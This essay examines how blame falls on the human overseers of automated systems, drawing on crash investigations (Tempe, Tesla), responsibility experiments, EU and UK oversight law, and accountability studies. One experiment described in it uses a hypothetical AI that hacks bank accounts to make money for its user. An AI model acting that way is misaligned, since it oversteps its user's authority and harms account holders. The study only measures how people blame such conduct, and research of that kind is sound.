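A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because of how engineers divide up control and how journalists report an accident.

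One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water couldn't get through. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

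Elish accepts that the operators made the accident much worse, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. No indicator showed that the valves were in the wrong position. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with the clogged pipe.

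Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the plant's management, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people hadn't failed. Elish objects that such accounts focus on the people closest to the controls and leave out the designers, managers and regulators who decided what those people could see and do.

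The moral crumple zone is an interpretation of a few well-known accidents. Elish did not measure how much blame the operators received or deserved, and did not set out to count the accidents in which the public blamed the manufacturer instead. The examples show that operators can be blamed for more than they controlled, but not how often this happens.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

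The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a driver-facing camera. The table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
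| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the woman, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system classifies her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms and the driver could take over if the danger was real. The system was designed not to brake hard when full braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own. Simulations by Volvo suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

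The last 1.2 seconds before the Uber crash fit Elish's description well. The drivers whose Level 2 system failed in a simulated bend took about that long or longer just to start steering, so a driver who waited for the Uber system to recognise the emergency would have had almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

At 45 mph, a car braking at about 0.7 g, close to the maximum for Uber's system, stops in roughly 100 feet. A driver who could see the woman when the sensors first detected her could therefore have taken almost four seconds to react and still have stopped in time. She would have been harder for a person to detect at night than for the sensors, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

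The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had previously put two people in each car but then removed one, and it rarely reviewed the video it had of its drivers. The NTSB also found that the pedestrian had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had contributed by doing too little to oversee the testing.

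The investigators described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, so a driver had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. That helps explain why a driver might stop watching the road, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a show. The findings don't show whether the driver felt less responsible because the car was driving. She may have felt fully responsible but thought the risk was tiny.

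The NTSB does not assign blame when it determines probable cause, and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors separately charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. They did not charge Uber, which had quickly settled with the woman's family. Billeaud and Snow (2023) report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. If she completed probation, the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

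Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It isn't, but the driver's main failure came before an instant response was necessary. It is more useful to ask whether one person can reasonably be expected to watch a car drive the same loop night after night when nobody checks that they are watching, and Uber was in a much better position than the driver to answer that.

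So the driver was only partly in a moral crumple zone, because she had enough control to deserve some of the blame. But the company faced no criminal charge, even though its decisions had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous.

### A jury divides the fault

Criminal courts decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. Civil juries can often divide fault into percentages, which gives a rough measure of how much blame an overseer keeps when a manufacturer is also in court.

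In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver's Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, had driven through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

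The damages were divided differently from the blame. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's one-third share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The driver had already settled with the victims. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and the rest to Tesla, which built the system. The shares had to add up to 100%, so any fault the jurors found with Tesla reduced the driver's share. The split therefore doesn't show that they thought him less culpable than someone who makes the same mistake in an ordinary car.

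Overseers may therefore get quite different impressions of how much blame they carry from criminal and civil law. Only the driver faced criminal charges in Tempe, but the company faces the larger payment in the Florida civil case.

### How early blame went wrong in Texas

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. Five days later, ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) reported that the woman's family was suing both Tesla and the driver.

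*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that investigators used the car's data to establish that the driver had switched the system on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit. A Tesla vice president had already said publicly that the driver had overridden the system. Without the data, it would have been easy to conclude that the car had made a mistake and the driver had failed to correct it.

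If these preliminary findings hold, the crash is a poor example of blame dilution or automation bias, because the driver's input overrode the machine, whereas an overseer who approves a bad action lets the machine's error through.

But the data do not settle how much the driver deserves blame, because they can show how hard a foot pressed the pedal but not whether the driver was conscious. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) describes an arrest affidavit in which the driver said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Nobody had pressed the brake in the minute before the crash, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter two weeks before NTSB published its findings. As of mid-July, he had not entered a plea, and NTSB had not determined the probable cause,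 according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

The case also shows why crash counts are weak evidence about overseers. Since 2016, US regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that they believed involved driver assistance. That count can include drivers who failed to watch, who watched but had too little time to react, or who overrode the system.

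### The same mistake with an AI or a human partner

Accidents differ in too many ways to show how automation itself affects blame. Vignette experiments avoid this problem by giving groups of people the same short written story with one detail changed, then asking who was responsible.

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four such studies, with about 1,800 people in total. They found that people accept more responsibility for a bank's lending mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is human. In one study, they asked 602 people to judge another person's responsibility, that of an employee. When the harm was serious, participants gave the employee 66 points out of 100 with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. When the harm was minor, they gave 65 and 54.

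The fourth study, of 601 people, is the most useful here because it included both points of view on the same kind of mistake.

| Teammate | Responsibility people gave themselves | Responsibility people gave another employee |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 56 | 64 |
| Human | 45 | 55 |

Outsiders held the employee more responsible than people held themselves, by about 8 points with an AI teammate and 10 with a human one. Having an AI teammate instead of a human one raised both scores by about the same amount, so it didn't create or widen the gap. This is some evidence against the idea that working with an AI gives people a uniquely false sense of safety from blame.

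However, real overseers have something to lose by admitting fault, so they might defend themselves more strongly, which would widen the gap. These stories also leave it unclear whose fault the mistake was, and an approval log would usually remove that uncertainty.

*Perceived responsibility in AI‑supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,653 people in Germany judged a doctor who looked for a tumour in a medical image with advice from either an AI or a colleague. The doctor always made the final decision. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the doctor's moral responsibility at 5.22 with the AI and 5.02 with the colleague. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

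People gave the AI a score of 1.78, well above zero but much lower than the colleague's 3.49. They also held the hospital's managers more responsible when the adviser was an AI, and scored the AI's developers higher than the people who had trained the colleague.

Krügel and colleagues also added up the scores of all the humans in the story. For wrong diagnoses, the total was 13.7 when the adviser was an AI and 15.8 when it was a colleague. If machines cannot bear moral responsibility, as many philosophers hold, then some responsibility was lost because the AI replaced a human adviser who would have been blamed. The doctor was held no less responsible, so the total can fall without reducing the responsibility assigned to the person who signs off.

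Neither research team included a case in which a person worked alone, so their results don't rule out that having an AI partner reduces the blame a person receives.

### When the overseer's control changes

*In the loop, out of sync* comes closer to supervising an automated system. It describes two online experiments with 780 people in total. In the story, an AI system that decides how urgently hospital patients need treatment wrongly gives one a low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital's board.

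The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. People held the nurse almost equally responsible in the first two roles. Their ratings for the third role differed from both by at least 1.39 standard deviations. The conference abstract doesn't state the direction, but presumably they held the nurse much less responsible in that role.

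If this carries over to AI agents, a developer would gain little protection from blame by switching from permission prompts to a mode where the agent acts by itself unless the developer interrupts, because outsiders would still see that the developer could have stopped it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the system was designed. In a good design, the system responded to the considerations that the people in charge would think decisive, and somebody understood its abilities and limits well enough to answer for its behaviour. When the design failed these requirements, ratings for the IT staff and the board changed, which the abstract describes as blame moving up the chain. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation that the nurse's role did not explain. The nurse's rating did not measurably change.

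Of these studies, this one gives the best experimental support for the moral crumple zone. When the system was badly designed, participants put more blame on the people who had built and bought it, but they did not blame the nurse any less. However, the stories may not have made clear that a bad design also makes errors harder for the nurse to catch. Participants who understood this might have been more lenient.

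### When outsiders blame the machine more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, seem to find the opposite. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses, and the AI 78 and the user 45 for blame.

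A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 50 | 74 |
| The method and the goal | 49 | 73 |

Blame for the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, so outsiders sometimes blame a person less because a machine was involved. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference. But the user had ordered a crime only in the case where the AI chose neither. Much of the fall probably reflects the user's innocent intentions in the other cases, which would also reduce blame for someone who hired a human assistant.

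In other experiments in the same paper, when the human and the AI swapped roles, people judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been, even for the same action. When the story also included the AI's developer, people saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI didn't change. A visible manufacturer can therefore take some of the responsibility off the user, as Tesla did in the Florida trial.

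### Why the results differ

The studies put the human in different positions and compared them with different alternatives.

| Study | The person judged | What the researchers changed | Effect on that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee who shares a task | The teammate was an AI instead of a human | More responsibility |
| Krügel and colleagues | A doctor who makes the final decision | The adviser was an AI instead of a human | Slightly more responsibility |
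| *In the loop, out of sync* | A nurse who can stop the system | The nurse had to authorise each decision instead of only being able to step in | Almost none |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user who sets a goal | The AI chose the method instead of the user | Much less blame |

People appear to blame whoever they think was free to choose otherwise. The bank employee, the doctor and the nurse could have done something about the bad decision, or seemed able to. The user who only asked for money didn't choose the hacking or get a chance to refuse it. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy helped explain their results, and Carro and Lagnado also interpret theirs in terms of autonomy.

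On this reading, a permission prompt changes how people see the user. Someone who asks an agent to fix the billing code and gets a faulty result resembles the user in the bank-hacking story, but looks more like the nurse if they clicked "approve" on the faulty edit. The click may have given them almost no control, because they couldn't tell what the edit would do, but it did give them a chance to say no. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a permission prompt.

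Overruling a machine can also expose a person to blame. In a mock-jury experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. But participants in Krügel and colleagues' German sample held a doctor who wrongly overruled the AI about as responsible as one who wrongly followed it.

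These two results may conflict less than they appear to. Krügel and colleagues asked about moral responsibility, and the doctor's scores were already close to the top of the scale. Mock jurors in a malpractice case decide whether a doctor was careless, and ignoring a correct warning looks more careless than missing something the AI also missed. A radiologist who fears blame from jurors like these therefore has a reason to defer to the AI's positive findings, whether or not they are right, which is what human review is supposed to prevent.

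These participants all read a short summary and already knew something had gone wrong. Few would have pictured forty-nine correct approvals before the fatal one. Real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts who can explain why a person stopped checking. They might be more lenient toward the overseer, or blame the manufacturer more, as the Miami jury did.

### Is the gap real, and is it fair?

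To show a gap between the responsibility overseers feel and the blame outsiders assign them, researchers need to ask both groups about the same event. Douer and Meyer did something close to this with pairs of participants, in which one classified items with help from an automated system while the other watched. The two broadly agreed on how capable the person and the system were. But those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations, and the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging how much the person had contributed.

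One would expect this pattern if dilution mainly affects how responsible people feel, rather than how much others blame them. But the result comes from a simple classification task in a laboratory, where nobody faced a penalty. In a real workplace, the cheese factory, managers similarly assigned the operator more responsibility than the ResQu model did. The fourth bank study also suggests a gap, but not one that grows when the partner is an AI.

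Observers in these studies were sometimes no more accurate than the people they judged. A manager would be mistaken to hold the drone supervisors who had only one available action fully at fault because their names were on the controls. So a disagreement between an overseer and an observer doesn't prove that the overseer is making excuses.

Whether the blame is fair depends on what the overseer could have done. It would be unfair to blame the drivers in the simulated bend, who had too little time, under Crootof and colleagues' test of power, information, judgment and time. The Tempe driver probably had enough time and needed only to look, so some blame was fair.

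The developer who approved the billing edit is a harder case. The developer could have refused the edit and could have got the necessary information by reading the code. But when errors are rare enough, a check costs more than it saves. If a company benefits from hundreds of skipped checks and then disciplines the developer for skipping the one that would have caught an error, it keeps the savings and passes the loss on to the developer. The developer would have much less reason to complain if each check would have saved $80 and the company had allowed time for it.

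Blaming a safety driver can be fair and still leave other causes of a crash unaddressed. Punishing one driver may make others put their phones away, provided they hear about it and believe it could happen to them, but it doesn't fix a car that delays braking in an emergency. After the Tempe crash, Uber made three changes that the safety driver could not have made: it put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring its drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

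## What laws ask of the human reviewer, and how token review has been judged

Uber made those changes after its car killed somebody. The EU's AI Act tries to make organisations think about the overseer beforehand. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

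Of the explanations for poor checking in the first section, this list mainly covers a lack of means and, to some extent, misplaced trust. It doesn't mention overseers who are tired, who almost never see an error, or who feel that someone else is responsible for the result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* included fitting intentions among its four requirements for an effective overseer, but Article 14 has no equivalent.

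Requiring awareness is also a weak safeguard. Of the 60 drivers whom Victor and colleagues trained to expect failures, 16 still hit the obstacle. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on AI providers neglects two other causes of automation bias, design and the context of use.

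The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd on camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule is based on the assumption that two people catch more false matches than one. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

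### Who must comply, and from when

Providers must build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle per hour.

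These two articles put duties on organisations, whereas traffic law puts them on the driver. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it does not breach either article, though their employer may have done so. So how responsible the reviewer feels depends mostly on what the employer does.

None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems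 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also softened companies' general duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate duty to give overseers the necessary training remains.

AI agents can fall under these rules, and the amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that certification bodies may be approved to assess. But an agent that edits billing code probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not require the developer's company to make the agent's fifty permission prompts easier to judge.

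### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives organizations an incentive to avoid the rule by paying someone just to click "approve". Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do to count as taking part in the decision.

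The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

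The UK now permits more solely automated decisions than the EU does, though it sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about any significant decision of this kind and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Companies therefore have less reason to invent a reviewer, because they can admit that the decision is automated. But the person who handles a complaint may still not look at it properly.

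### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Dutch courts considered what counts as real human review in a case involving four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious activity, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

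In 2021, a court accepted Uber's review of drivers' cases as human intervention because two employees had made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had said its staff in Kraków investigated each case manually, but had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of staff contacting a driver after a warning and making a decision based on the conversation.

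The fourth driver's case had the opposite outcome. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

An interview is reasonable evidence because it can give the reviewer information the software didn't have. In ResQu terms, a reviewer who has only the same information as the machine, and is worse at judging it, contributes little. But an interview can also be symbolic. Uber still closed this driver's account, and holding an interview doesn't show that it could have changed the decision.

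Uber had to show that the review was real and failed to do so, but the ruling doesn't prove that the team in Kraków ignored the other drivers' files. That burden of proof puts pressure on companies to record what reviewers looked at and when they changed an outcome. Such records would be useful even if no case ever reached court.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber could suspend drivers' accounts automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings, and close them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that human review had been inadequate. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver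 suspensions*).

A fine of that size gives a company good reason to pay for proper review, but it affects the reviewers only through what the company does next. Uber could give them more time and authority, or tell them they will lose their jobs if it is fined again. Either might make reviewers more careful, but the second could also create a moral crumple zone.

### A credit score that settles the matter

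The human reviewer and the machine can also belong to different organisations. The German credit agency SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and banks use these scores when deciding on loans. Formally, SCHUFA only supplies information and the bank decides.

The EU's Court of Justice disregarded this division in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would have let companies circumvent Article 22. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the court left the German judges to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this case.

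The evidence here is outcomes rather than what anyone at the bank did, so the test is hard to evade, and a bank can't pass it just by adding a signature. But like the approval rates for permission prompts, it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked, because nearly all the low scorers may really have been bad risks. High agreement is a good reason to investigate the review, but it doesn't prove by itself that the review was token.

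### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The time spent on a review can be enough to show that it was token. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the American health insurer Cigna in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A Cigna system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. If they didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

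Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these sign-offs were nominal. A longer time would not have proved that the reviews were genuine, because people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them took about as long as those working alone and still missed more defects.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process speeds up payment and doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. The system's rules were simple, so many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' policies, and careful review would then have changed few of them. But the doctors had little personal reason to find the wrong denials, because the patients paid for them and Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal. Diluted responsibility could explain the doctors' behaviour, but so could the fact that Cigna had designed the job to take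 a second per claim.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

A doctor's signature can make an automatic denial look like a medical judgement. Ben Green makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors escape accountability.

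Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* suggests this as a promising approach for the EU.

One reply is that the policies fail because they are vague. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do, and to regulate the human and the machine as one system. A reviewer meant to correct errors needs time, information and the power to overrule the machine, while one meant to hear a driver's side of the story needs to meet the driver. Michigan's unemployment fraud system is also evidence against dismissing human review, since far fewer of its accusations were wrong when a reviewer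 took part.

The reviewed accusations also support Green's worry, since an agency could have pointed to the reviewers as a safeguard while nearly half of its accusations were false. Green's position is close to the call for better-specified duties, because a duty to prove that oversight works is itself well specified. But if no version of the human's job can be shown to work, Green would have the agency give up the algorithm, whereas better-specified duties could lead it to keep redesigning the job.

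### Why compliance is hard to test

Both approaches need a way to tell whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to assess this. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about over-trust, whether the overseer has been trained, and whether there is a stop button. Such an audit is cheap, but a company could satisfy every item with an overseer who never catches anything.

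The other way is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time, and to record whether they detect bad outputs and overrule them correctly. This measures vigilance directly, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods by running an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

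Such tests take a long time when errors are rare. If an overseer catches 40 out of 50 errors, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. If the system errs once in 200 actions, the auditor would need about 10,000 actions to see 50 errors, which is 83 hours of work at 30 seconds per action. Planting extra errors would shorten the test, but overseers who see an error every few minutes may be more alert than usual.

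Some of the law's aims have no agreed right answer to score against. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, including fair treatment, but Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify whatever they had done as the best possible option. The EU has now allowed more time for the standards, but this doesn't make detection easier to measure.

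### A person, an ability or a result

The first Amsterdam court was satisfied that a person had made the decision, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the person could influence the outcome. Article 14 similarly requires that overseers have certain abilities. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. A company could therefore meet the wording with overseers who are trained, well informed and have authority, but have stopped paying attention.

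Another approach is to loosen oversight in stages, depending on the system's record. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe mild acne creams. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out, reviews the next 400 after they go out, and from then on checks only a sample.

Loosening review like this is sensible if physicians actually check the early prescriptions. If they find no errors in the first 100, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 3%. After 500 with no errors, it falls to about 0.6%. For a mild acne cream, that may well be low enough to stop reading every prescription.

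But a physician who approved the first 100 prescriptions without looking would produce the same spotless record as one who checked them all and found nothing wrong. The record can justify less review only if someone also tests the reviewers, for instance by slipping in a few prescriptions they should refuse.

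## Tests of ways to make overseers feel and act accountable

Researchers can test whether physicians read the prescriptions they approve by adding a few wrong ones to the queue. To test whether accountability would make them read more, researchers have to change what overseers must answer for without changing the system they oversee. Few experiments do this, and several of them use students and simulated aircraft.

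### Students and pilots who had to explain themselves

In the best-known of these experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a computerised flight task and an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for other goals, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same improvement. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance.

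All the students had the same aid, so rare errors and a lack of means to catch them can't fully explain what the other students missed. But the accountable students may have checked harder to avoid looking foolish rather than because they felt more responsible. The goals that didn't help also matter in practice. If a manager holds developers accountable for shipping on Friday, reading the agent's edits carefully can only delay the release.

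Members of the same research group had earlier imposed a similar kind of accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, and it made no significant difference to performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers compared pilots by what they reported afterwards and did not assign some of them to be held accountable. Double-checking may have made pilots feel accountable, or conscientious pilots may do both. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link in two samples, but it also relied on how accountable people felt, and its samples may include some of the same pilots.

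The student and pilot experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Professional pilots already answer for what they do in the cockpit, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. If so, accountability should help most where overseers don't already expect to answer for their decisions.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that should have been on their instruments but weren't. A developer asked a week later to explain the fiftieth approval may sincerely remember reading an edit they never read. Anyone who questions overseers afterwards therefore needs a record made at the time of the decision.

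*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, comes closest to measuring felt responsibility and missed errors in the same people. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events, but it missed six out of 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it.

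Skitka then asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". The more they agreed, the more errors they had made, as the blame dilution hypothesis predicts. The correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But a student who had followed the aid without looking at the gauges could truthfully agree with the statement, so the answers partly describe the behaviour they are meant to explain. Errors also rose with the belief that the aid made responses more accurate (0.44 and 0.59), and that belief looks more like trust than blame dilution.

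A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students pick out enemies in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. If the groups were equal, each condition had only about 13 students, so the difference could have disappeared by chance. People also get far more reminders to check an aid that is wrong four times in ten than an agent that fails once in several hundred actions.

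In all of these experiments, an authority figure may have been nearby. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) tried to remove that influence. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in the individual scores of player and partner. They did not differ significantly in combined score or in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. So what people were told seems to have changed how they acted without measurably changing how accountable they felt. Some of the players who thought nobody was collecting data may also not have tried very hard.

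### Reminders of responsibility and warnings about errors

Telling overseers that the decision is theirs is the easiest intervention, and companies already do it in manuals and terms of use. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Check the box!* with 93 people who chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group got general information about the system, another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers recorded how far each person looked beyond the dashboard's summary.

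| Average per person | General information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on the third level of the dashboard, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first task | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second task | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Own rating of decision quality | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

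By some measures, the warning made people look at more of the evidence. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure in the table. Neither instruction led people to choose significantly more suitable applicants. People given the warning still rated their own decisions more highly, so an employer who relied on those ratings would have thought the warning a success.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, so reminding them of their responsibility adds little. A reminder is also weaker than expecting to have to defend a decision to a particular person. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

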